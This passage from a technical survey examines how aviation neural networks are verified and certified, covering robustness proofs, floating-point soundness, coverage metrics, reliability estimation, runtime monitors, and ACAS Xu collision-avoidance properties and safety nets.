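The certificate also applies only to *G*, so an aircraft that runs *N* once per frame gets no guarantee. To use *G*, the aircraft must run *N* on many noisy copies of every frame. If it uses too few copies, the vote can differ from the true majority.

### An Airbus classifier for objects on the runway

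In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied a verifier to a prototype neural network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and classifies images as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. Airbus took the images from videos of taxiing aircraft, cropped them around the object and reduced them to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, so the network does not have to find the object itself.

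The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3%). The researchers checked only these 1,145, so premise 2 holds at every reference input they used, provided the labels are right. They considered noise in each pixel, brightness shifts that were the same for every pixel, and changes in contrast around a fixed grey level. For brightness, they added one input to the network for the size of the shift and let Marabou vary it. The brightness and noise results exclude 48 pictures on which the analysis timed out.

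| Perturbation | Pictures proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 | 97.8% |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 | 87.3% |
| Noise, up to 0.05 per pixel | 235 of 1,097 | 21.4% |
| Noise, up to 0.1 per pixel | 14 of 1,097 | 1.3% |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,103 of 1,145 | 96.3% |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 of 1,145 | 73.3% |

Of the pictures not proved robust to noise of 0.05, Marabou found a counterexample for 325 and reached no result for the other 537, so the low share proved robust does not mean that the network failed on all the rest. The evidence at 0.1 is clearer, with counterexamples for 829 pictures. The counterexamples support Elboher and colleagues' conclusion that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The noise set also allows far more kinds of change than the other two.

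They find the brightness result somewhat reassuring, since outdoor lighting is hard to predict. But real lighting rarely changes every pixel equally; a shadow, for example, may darken only half of a vehicle. Their formula also lets pixel values go past pure white, where a camera would cap them, so the set leaves out overexposed pictures.

The work took a lot of computing even at this resolution. Elboher and colleagues allowed more than six hours for each question and 80 hours for each picture. They skipped about 60% of the verifier runs by reusing answers, because a network that is robust to a large change is also robust to a smaller change of the same kind. Airbus does not intend to use this network in its products as it stands.

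### Detecting faults in satellite reaction wheels

A satellite turns by speeding up or slowing down a spinning disk called a reaction wheel. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies software that checks measurements of the wheel's speed and friction for signs of wear. A conventional program first turns the measurements into histograms. Two neural networks, each with a single hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, then check the histograms for two types of anomaly and assign each anomaly an urgency level from 1 to 3.

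At this size, Marabou always reached an answer, but no available tool could analyse the conventional program. To find out how the whole system reacts when the measurements change, the researchers altered each series of measurements 10 times and ran the program on all 10 versions. They took the lowest and highest value of each histogram bar from the results. Marabou then checked whether the network gives the same answer for every histogram between those limits.

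The proof covers every histogram in that range, but the range was estimated from 10 altered series. An eleventh might produce a histogram outside it, and some histograms inside it might not correspond to any real measurements. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that using 100 altered series widened the range by only about 2%, which suggests that 10 give a reasonable estimate. Even so, because the range is an estimate, the proof about the network provides only strong test evidence about the system.

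Experts on the satellites helped choose six perturbations: three kinds of random noise, a slowly growing sensor error, missing data and a change of scale. Longuet and colleagues plot the shares of series proved robust but don't tabulate them. Scale changes of more than 2% strongly affected both networks' classifications. Removing up to half of the data made little difference for most classes. The researchers proved more series robust when they ignored the urgency level and required only that the network still detect the anomaly. Relaxing the property in this way suits the requirement, since a wrong urgency level matters less than a missed fault.

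They also proved results that don't depend on a reference input. For example, one network reports its anomaly at urgency 1 for every histogram that stays below certain limits and has a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83. This region excludes 11% of the known histograms of that class. They found similar regions for two of the network's other three classes, but for none of the second network's anomaly classes. These proofs establish the network's output throughout a region, but whether that output is correct for every histogram there again depends on premise 3.

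### Does the proof apply to the installed network?

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1. Two computers can therefore run the same network on the same picture and get different outputs because they do the operations in a different order.

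Rounding can make the installed network behave differently from the one the engineers analysed, which would make premise 6 false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this is a practical problem by finding inputs to an already trained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

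One remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up in its own arithmetic, so that the true result of the exact formula always lies between them. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because such a verifier gives correct bounds on the exact formula, but the aircraft computes a rounded version. They built networks that detect features of the computer running them, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently as a result. A hypothetical unit that computes the sum above would be such a detector, since its output of 0 or 1 could switch the rest of the network to another answer. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

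Somebody has to design a network to behave like this, so the result is most worrying when a developer gets a network from a supplier it does not trust. For an honestly trained network, a large margin gives some protection against rounding errors, but a margin barely above zero does not. If a proof shows that the margin is at least 0.4, and the developer can show that rounding on the aircraft's computer changes it by less than 0.001, then rounding cannot change the network's answer.

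The developer can also narrow the gap by fixing the order and precision of the network's arithmetic operations on the aircraft and verifying that version. Szász and colleagues argue that proofs that account for the deployed arithmetic are significantly harder to compute. Integer arithmetic would remove part of the difficulty, because integer sums are the same in any order if they stay within range. But converting a network to integers changes its weights, so the developer would need to prove its robustness again.

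### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and they contain bugs as well as rounding errors. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, which is how a late bug in Agate, a VNN-COMP entry, came to light. But a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Some benchmarks therefore contain problems with known answers. Some of the 60 problems in SoundnessBench have hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong. Another benchmark converts 100 logic puzzles into networks, half of which have a counterexample. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool gains little by guessing. Passing these benchmarks makes a verifier more credible, but they can miss a bug that affects only other networks.

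Rounding also complicates the judging of competitions between tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be judged correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the permitted set and ran the network on a fixed version of the software. They tolerated an error of up to 0.0001 in the output, but a counterexample that relied on this tolerance did not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that these rules make the results repeatable but do not settle which result is correct on another computer.

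### Checkable proofs and qualified tools

A verifier can also record its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. For the small network with changes of up to 0.3, the record would begin by splitting the proof into two cases, *h*₁ active and *h*₁ inactive. In the active case, a wrong answer requires 2*x*₂ ≤ 0, but every input in the set has *x*₂ ≥ 0.2, so 2*x*₂ ≥ 0.4. In the inactive case, a wrong answer requires *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0, but adding the lower limits on the inputs gives *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0.9.

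The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors, and it doesn't need any information about how the verifier found the proof. For a real network, the record may contain thousands of cases. One version of Marabou produces such proofs, and Elboher and colleagues name this as a next step for the Airbus work. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it is still about the exact formula, so the objection of Szász and colleagues still applies.

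Aviation already has a procedure for establishing that a tool can be trusted. Under DO-178C and its companion standard DO-330, a developer must qualify a tool if its output replaces work that DO-178C requires and nobody checks that output separately. Qualification means writing requirements for the tool and showing that it meets them, in more detail where an error in the tool could have more serious consequences. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires the developer to justify the claim that the method is sound.

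Research verifiers change every year and rarely come with such records. An extreme case is vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent. Its ranking is evidence that it solves many problems, but qualification under DO-330 would also require documented requirements and tests traced to them. If a verifier produces checkable proofs, an applicant could qualify only the small checker, because it would reject a proof made faulty by a mistake in the verifier.

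## From tested inputs to the whole operating domain

A test or proof covers the perturbation sets that engineers chose, but a network on an aircraft in service also receives inputs outside them. Premise 5 is meant to address this by requiring the sets either to cover the operating domain or to sample it well enough to bound the failure rate.

Full coverage is realistic only for networks with few inputs. Suppose a network has five inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do, each scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation set that is 0.1 wide in every input is a box that fills 0.1⁵, or 1/100,000, of the input space. A thousand such boxes cover at most 1% of the space. An engineer could still cover all of it with a grid of 100,000 boxes, although some of the proofs might take hours.

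No achievable number of test pictures would cover a meaningful share of the input space. For a million-pixel picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, a set that lets every pixel change by up to 0.02 either way fills 0.04^1,000,000 of the space, a decimal that starts with almost 1.4 million zeros.

Volume is the wrong measure of test coverage for pictures. Almost every point in the space of possible pictures looks like random static, which a working camera never produces, so a network's behaviour there has no bearing on the aircraft. Some of the pictures a camera does produce are also far more common than others. A fleet may photograph runways in clear daylight thousands of times a day and a half-cleared runway in snow a few times a year. To judge how much a set of tests covers, an engineer needs the operational profile, which gives these frequencies.

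A profile for images is hard to write down, so many researchers looked for a measure of coverage inside the network that they could calculate without a profile.

### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of statement coverage in ordinary software. *DeepXplore* argues for the measure because it varies with the tests, whereas a single picture can run all of a network's code. In three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test pictures activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units.

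Other experiments gave very different figures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites one in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage. The threshold for counting a neuron as covered probably explains part of the difference. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six units in which the same activations count as 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. The aircraft's requirements don't determine which threshold is right.

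Researchers then proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines several. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) added a family that, according to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), was inspired by MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C. The last row below describes one member of that family.

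| Measure | What the tests must reach |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Each unit's output exceeds a threshold |
| *k*-multisection coverage | Each unit's output falls in every one of *k* equal sections of its range on the training data |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Each unit's output goes above and below that range |
| Top-*k* coverage | Each unit is among the *k* most active in its layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, the earlier unit switches on or off, no other unit in its layer switches, and the later unit switches too |

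The two-unit network from the discussion of proofs has *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and outputs "runway" if *h*₂ − *h*₁ is above zero. The input (1, 0.5) activates both hidden units, so testing it alone gives 100% neuron coverage. The input (1, −0.1) also activates both, but the network outputs "no runway". If that output is wrong, a developer who stopped testing after the first input because coverage was complete would miss the fault.

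Sign-sign coverage, with the final answer treated as the later unit, needs three inputs here, such as (0.3, 0.5), (0.5, −0.1) and (−0.5, 0.2). Only *h*₁ switches between the first input and the second, and only *h*₂ switches between the first and the third. The answer changes both times. The three tests show that each unit can affect the answer by itself, much as MC/DC tests do for the conditions in a decision.

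The resemblance to MC/DC is limited. An unexecuted line of ordinary code leads a reviewer to a missing test or requirement, but an inactive unit in a neural network doesn't, because it can't be traced to a particular test or requirement.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage might still be useful if test sets with higher coverage exposed more failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by modifying two standard attacks to spread activity more evenly over a network's units, as well as change its answer. This raised coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 pictures in total, for eight networks. Six networks classified digits or small photographs, and two steered a car.

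They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set, with 64 results for each:

| Quality | Strongly positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the pictures look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Part of the negative result may come from the method, because optimizing an attack for two goals limits how well it can achieve either. The experiment also measures failures only by attack success. The result is therefore good evidence against raising coverage for its own sake, but weaker evidence about using coverage to compare test sets that engineers collected for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider the measure useless.

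In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) used retraining to test whether a network's quality rises with coverage, and Yang and colleagues repeated and extended their experiments on four datasets. A program altered training pictures, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. The researchers kept the altered pictures that the network got wrong and that also raised coverage, added them to the training data in stages, and retrained the network. The networks' quality did not rise steadily with coverage on any measure.

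Yang and colleagues also compared networks retrained on failures that raised coverage with those retrained on failures that did not. They found no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Coverage may still have a benefit that was too small or irregular for the experiment to detect. Gradient-based attacks found significantly more failures than the coverage-guided program.

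In one of their results, networks retrained against gradient attacks became less accurate on the pictures produced by the coverage-guided program. This supports using more than one kind of test, because the two methods evidently find different failures and success against one is poor evidence about the other.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why early studies were more favourable. Adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that these measures define, so a program that searches for them finds some wherever it looks, and finding them is little evidence about coverage. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that would apply even to a much better measure. High coverage means that the tests exercised the features the network learned in training. If the training pictures contained no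 snow, the network may have no units that respond to snow, and a test set without snow can still reach full coverage. This objection is the most serious for premise 5, because developers most need a coverage measure to reveal the conditions they forgot.

### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, return to the operational profile and combine it with robustness results. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each, the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell *i*, and the probability *λ*ᵢ that the network gets an input from that cell wrong. The failure rate per input is then

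*λ* = Σ Opᵢ × *λ*ᵢ.

With three very large cells and invented numbers, the sum for a runway detector might look like this:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Haze | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00118 |

Snow accounts for 1% of the inputs and 85% of the failures. At an airport where 10% of the inputs show snow and 81% show clear weather, the same network would have a failure rate of 0.0102, almost nine times as high. A test set with equal numbers of pictures from the three cells would give an error of 0.034, which is too high for both airports. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually do collect balanced data, because they want the network to perform well on every category.

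Zhao and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it differs from the *required* one, even if it is stable within the cell. If a developer knows the required answer for a whole cell and a verifier proves that the network gives it throughout, the cell's failure rate is zero. The sum therefore uses premises 2, 3 and 4 separately for each cell, and the frequencies supply premise 5.

To make premise 3 plausible, they choose cells smaller than the shortest distance between examples with different labels. They estimate the frequencies by smoothing the available data into a continuous distribution, and the failure rates by running the network on random inputs from each cell. They cautiously assign a failure rate of 1 to cells that contain examples with conflicting labels. For cells that contain no examples, they take the network's most common answer as the required one. This can underestimate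 the failure rate, because a network that was wrong throughout such a cell would appear perfect there.

They tried the method on artificial data, in which each input is a point in a square, and on two picture datasets:

| Data | Error on test set | Average failure rate over cells | Failure rate weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
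| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the pictures, the weighted rate is higher than the test error because the neighbourhoods of the test pictures contain failures that the test set doesn't. The result for the square is harder to accept. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data is a random sample from the profile, which would make the 1.80% a direct estimate of the failure rate. Yet they put the upper limit on that rate, with 97.5% confidence, at 0.49%. (Their formula and listed variance would give 0.88%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, but even the higher limit is well below 1.80%.) The labels that the network supplied for empty cells are one possible cause of the low limit.

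The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The square needed 62,500 cells, and a picture of any size would need far more than anyone could check. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each picture to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided that smaller space into cells. They evaluated only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, and give no upper limits for these two estimates.

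They also suggest a cautious version, in which the developer evaluates the most frequent cells until these account for, say, 99% of the profile and assumes that the network always fails in the rest. The estimate is then at least 1%. To support a claim of one failure in a million inputs this way, the developer would have to evaluate cells that account for all but a millionth of the profile and know the frequencies that precisely.

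### How many tests a low failure rate needs

A developer can avoid cells altogether by drawing test inputs at random from the profile and counting failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001. One failure in *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. If the developer then retrains the network to remove the failure, all the weights may change, so the developer has to start the count again.

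The bound needs no information about the network's structure, but the sample must come from the profile. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a certification scheme, developed at the testing company TÜV Austria, that makes this condition explicit. The scheme requires a precise statistical definition of the system's operating domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. Frames from one video don't count as independent. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour, but all the frames from one landing in fog are closer to one independent test than to thousands.

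Flight testing is a practical way to show moderate failure rates. Showing at most one failure in 100,000 flight hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying continuously would accumulate in about four months. Showing at most one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

Butler and Finelli made the same argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a 10-hour mission, which is ten times as strict. The expected test time until a single failure is then 10¹⁰ hours, which would take 1.14 million years with one unit on test or 114 years with 10,000.

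Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program whose failure rate fell quickly as its programmers removed six bugs, their model predicted that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years. The other is redundancy. If three units fail independently, each once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But the developer would have to show that degree of independence, and they argue that no experiment can. The same objection applies to the three camera units in the GE runway system.

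Simulation can test many more cases. If a network makes one critical decision per landing, and a simulated landing takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could run three billion landings in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli accept that systems which receive inputs rarely and run quickly can be tested this way, although they did not expect critical control systems to be among them. For a network that processes images, the failure rate measured in the simulator would hold for the aircraft only if the simulator generated each condition as often as it occurs in operation and the network reacted to simulated images as it does to real ones.

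Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For neural networks, this suggests that statistical testing can provide much of the support for premise 5 where a failure would be minor, but only a small part of it where a failure would be catastrophic.

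### Artificial changes and real ones

Real pictures of rare conditions are expensive to collect, so developers often simulate the conditions by adding noise, blur or fog to ordinary pictures. These altered pictures support premise 5 only if a network that performs well under the simulated conditions also performs well under the real ones.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs under 213 conditions. Some were artificial corruptions and attacks. Others were natural changes, such as photographs that other researchers had collected later or frames from videos.

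More accurate networks tend to do better on every test set, so any method that raises accuracy could appear to improve robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a network's accuracy on changed photographs exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary ones predicts. If networks with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically score 63% on newly collected ones, a network that scores 75% on the ordinary photographs and 64% on the new ones exceeds the prediction by only one percentage point.

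By this measure, robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Most proposed methods for making networks robust gave no protection against the natural changes tested. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disputed the general conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They found that training on artificially altered pictures improved accuracy under some real changes, particularly those that affect texture and fine detail, such as blur, but not under others, such as a change in the part of the world where the pictures were taken. The two studies are compatible if the benefit depends on how closely the artificial change resembles the real one.

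Later work supports the emphasis on data. Some networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images were much more robust to natural changes than earlier networks. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes one at a time and attributed the improvement mainly to the variety of the training images.

These experiments used everyday photographs, so the figures don't transfer to runway cameras. But the results are a reason to require developers to justify using artificial pictures as evidence. Before using simulated snow to support premise 5, a developer should compare the network's errors on simulated and real snow, at least for the airports where real pictures exist.

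### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project on how applicants could meet its objectives for machine learning. Three French organisations carried it out: Airbus Protect, the national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a tool for proving robustness. They applied existing methods to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft from pictures, and using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises the results and presents the contractors' views, not EASA's.

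On robustness, they conclude that most of the properties anyone can currently verify are local. Verification of the whole domain is possible only in special cases where the network has few inputs. They recommend combining methods, because each has a different weakness:

| Kind of method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Works on large networks by sampling | Cannot sample a large input space exhaustively |
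| Formal | Gives the strongest results | Limited in how much of the input space it can cover |
| Empirical, such as field trials | Tests the running system | Gives less confidence and needs human judgement |

Combining methods covers more of the domain than using any one alone. But if a verifier checks the neighbourhoods of 1,000 pictures and a test sample contains 10,000 more, a claim about the remaining pictures still depends on the sample being representative.

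The project also looked for ways to check whether a dataset is complete and representative. Galibert and colleagues drew on more than 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that influence this. None of the tools they tested isolated even some of these factors. All the results needed expert interpretation, partly because an objective check would require knowing the true extent and frequency of what the data should represent. Galibert and colleagues consider classification tasks reasonably well served and tasks such as transcription much less so.

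They also tried to establish premise 5 through generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data already used, provided both come from the same source. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep networks, the kind normally used for perception tasks. Even a precise bound would not apply to conditions missing from the data.

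### Certifying one output at a time

If nobody can cover the domain in advance, an aircraft could check each input when it arrives. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a monitor. When the network classifies a picture, the monitor makes 1,000 copies with small random changes, runs the network on all of them, and counts how many get the same answer as the original. If the count is above a threshold, the monitor certifies the answer. Otherwise it passes the picture to a person.

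The procedure resembles randomised smoothing, but it is meant to detect adversarial examples. It relies on the assumption that these lie in small regions, so that most pictures near an adversarial example are classified differently from it. Before use, the developer chooses the size of the changes and the threshold separately for each class, using examples of correctly classified and attacked pictures.

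Katz and colleagues tested the monitor on two networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. On one of them, ResNet, it flagged between 88% and 99% of the attacked pictures, depending on the class, and certified between 51% and 99% of the correct answers on unaltered pictures. It did best on frogs, with 99% on both measures. For cats, it sent about half of the correct answers to a person, who would have no time to review them on a landing aircraft.

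The paper is inconsistent about what these rates mean for aviation. It claims in its introduction that the results for some classes meet aerospace requirements, but concedes in its evaluation that the results as a whole do not. The concession is easier to defend, because even for frogs the monitor missed about 1% of the attacked pictures, and the paper doesn't estimate how often such pictures would occur in flight. Without that frequency, nobody can convert the 1% into a failure rate and compare it with one in a billion hours.

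The tests also left out the network's ordinary mistakes, because Katz and colleagues removed every picture that the network misclassified without an attack. Those mistakes matter more for premise 5 than attacks do. If a network has never learned to recognise a snowplough and classifies a picture of one as "clear", it will probably classify all 1,000 altered copies as "clear" too, and the monitor will certify the wrong answer.

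## Requirements that robustness does not express

Premises 1 and 7 of the argument concern the requirement itself. Premise 1 is that the requirement specifies which outputs are acceptable for every input in the domain, and premise 7 is that the system works if the component meets the requirement. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is a good case for examining both premises because its designers have a complete record of the advice it should give, and simple equations describe how an aircraft responds to that advice.

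### Two properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft advice on how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in altitude, and the previous advice. The advice is either "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a left or right turn that is weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

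The designers calculated the best advice in advance, using a probabilistic model of encounters, and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network handles one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. It scores the five possible outputs, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

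Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier of the same name. Two of them are:

| Property | Inputs covered | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft; own speed at least 980 ft/s, intruder's at least 960 ft/s | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advice |
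| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 ft away and approaching from the left; neither speed above 400 ft/s | "Strong right" is the best advice |

Neither property is a form of local robustness. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust but violate both. A network that advised a left turn at 1,600 ft and a right turn at 1,700 ft would satisfy property 3, even though its output changes. Property 5 does require the same advice throughout its region, but it also specifies which advice, so a network that always advised "strong left" there would fail.

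*Reluplex* treats robustness as a separate class of property and tests it at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At two of them, the advice changes within a distance of 0.05. Such a change is not a fault if the input lies near a point where the advice in the table also changes.

The verifier proved property 3 for all 42 networks it applies to and property 5 for the one network it applies to. It found a violation of property 8, which limits the advice that may follow a "weak left" when the aircraft are far apart in altitude. The network's output differed from the lookup table's there, so the developers planned to retrain the network.

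Property 2 failed for a different reason. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The property was stricter than the system needed. Proving a badly chosen property would have been equally unhelpful, and a verifier cannot detect that a property is badly chosen.

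The ten properties are also far from a complete requirement. For 40 of the 45 networks, only properties 1 to 4 apply, and together they cover about 0.02% of the input range. Property 7 covers the whole input range of one network, but the verifier timed out on it.

### Using the lookup table as the specification

The table itself comes much closer to satisfying premise 1, because it gives the right advice at every point of a grid over the operating domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published by researchers at the German Aerospace Center in August 2026, uses such tables as complete specifications. The researchers worked with HCAS and VCAS, two open-source simplifications of the ACAS X family that give horizontal and vertical advice. They built each safety net in three steps:

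1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run them on every grid point and compare their advice with the table's.
3. Store the table's advice for each point where they differ.

In flight, the system rounds its input to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the store. It uses the stored advice if the point is there and the network's advice otherwise. The researchers set aside no test data because they wanted the networks to memorise a finite table rather than generalise from a sample.

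| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points where the table overrides | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The network's rate of agreement with the table affects only the number of stored corrections. A network that agreed less often would need more corrections, but the combined system would still match the table at every grid point.

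The paper compares these sizes with a table of at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, which makes the savings look larger than they are. The HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller, and a plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. It would give the same advice as the safety nets and use less space than either. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. They also point out that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network instead of 53,792. Compression could be worthwhile at that scale, but they have not tested it.

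### Between the grid points

Agreement at grid points is weaker than agreement over continuous regions, because real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. If the network ran on unrounded inputs, its advice could be wrong anywhere between two points where it is right. Rounding the inputs makes the output constant in the cell around each grid point, so premise 4 holds there by construction. Premise 3 is still not established, because the right advice may change inside a cell.

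The original system estimates scores between grid points by interpolating from the neighbouring points. Suppose that turning beats "clear of conflict" by 3 points when the intruder is 5,000 ft away and loses by 1 point at 7,000 ft. The advice then changes at 6,500 ft with interpolation but at 6,000 ft with rounding, so between those distances the safety net advises "clear of conflict" where the original system would advise a turn.

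HCAS has grid points every 9 degrees in direction, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 10,000 ft, this moves the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 785 ft, which is more than the 500 ft separation within which an encounter counts as a near mid-air collision.

Mathieu Damour and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier 2021 study. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, they divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice was consistent with the table's throughout each box. If the verifiers could not confirm this, the table took over for the whole box. The best two configurations agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. These rates are lower than the one for HCAS, but they support a stronger claim. They cover only fixed speeds and aircraft with no vertical separation, and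 the networks took up 122 to 218 MB.

### Collisions in the closed loop

A network that matches the table is only as safe as the table, so establishing premise 7 requires showing that aircraft following the advice avoid each other.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tests whether the original ACAS Xu networks are safe in a closed loop, where the network's advice changes the aircraft's course and the new positions become the network's next input. The analysis favours the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately. Bak and Tran argue that a safe system should at least be safe under these conditions.

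Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions. They divided all the near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million small groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those states would produce the advice that leads to the collision. It repeated this second by second until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were so far apart that the encounter had not yet begun. To keep the number of states finite, the program rounded them to a grid. Whenever it found a complete path to a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

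They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the network turns the aircraft back into it. The encounter might have ended safely without the system.

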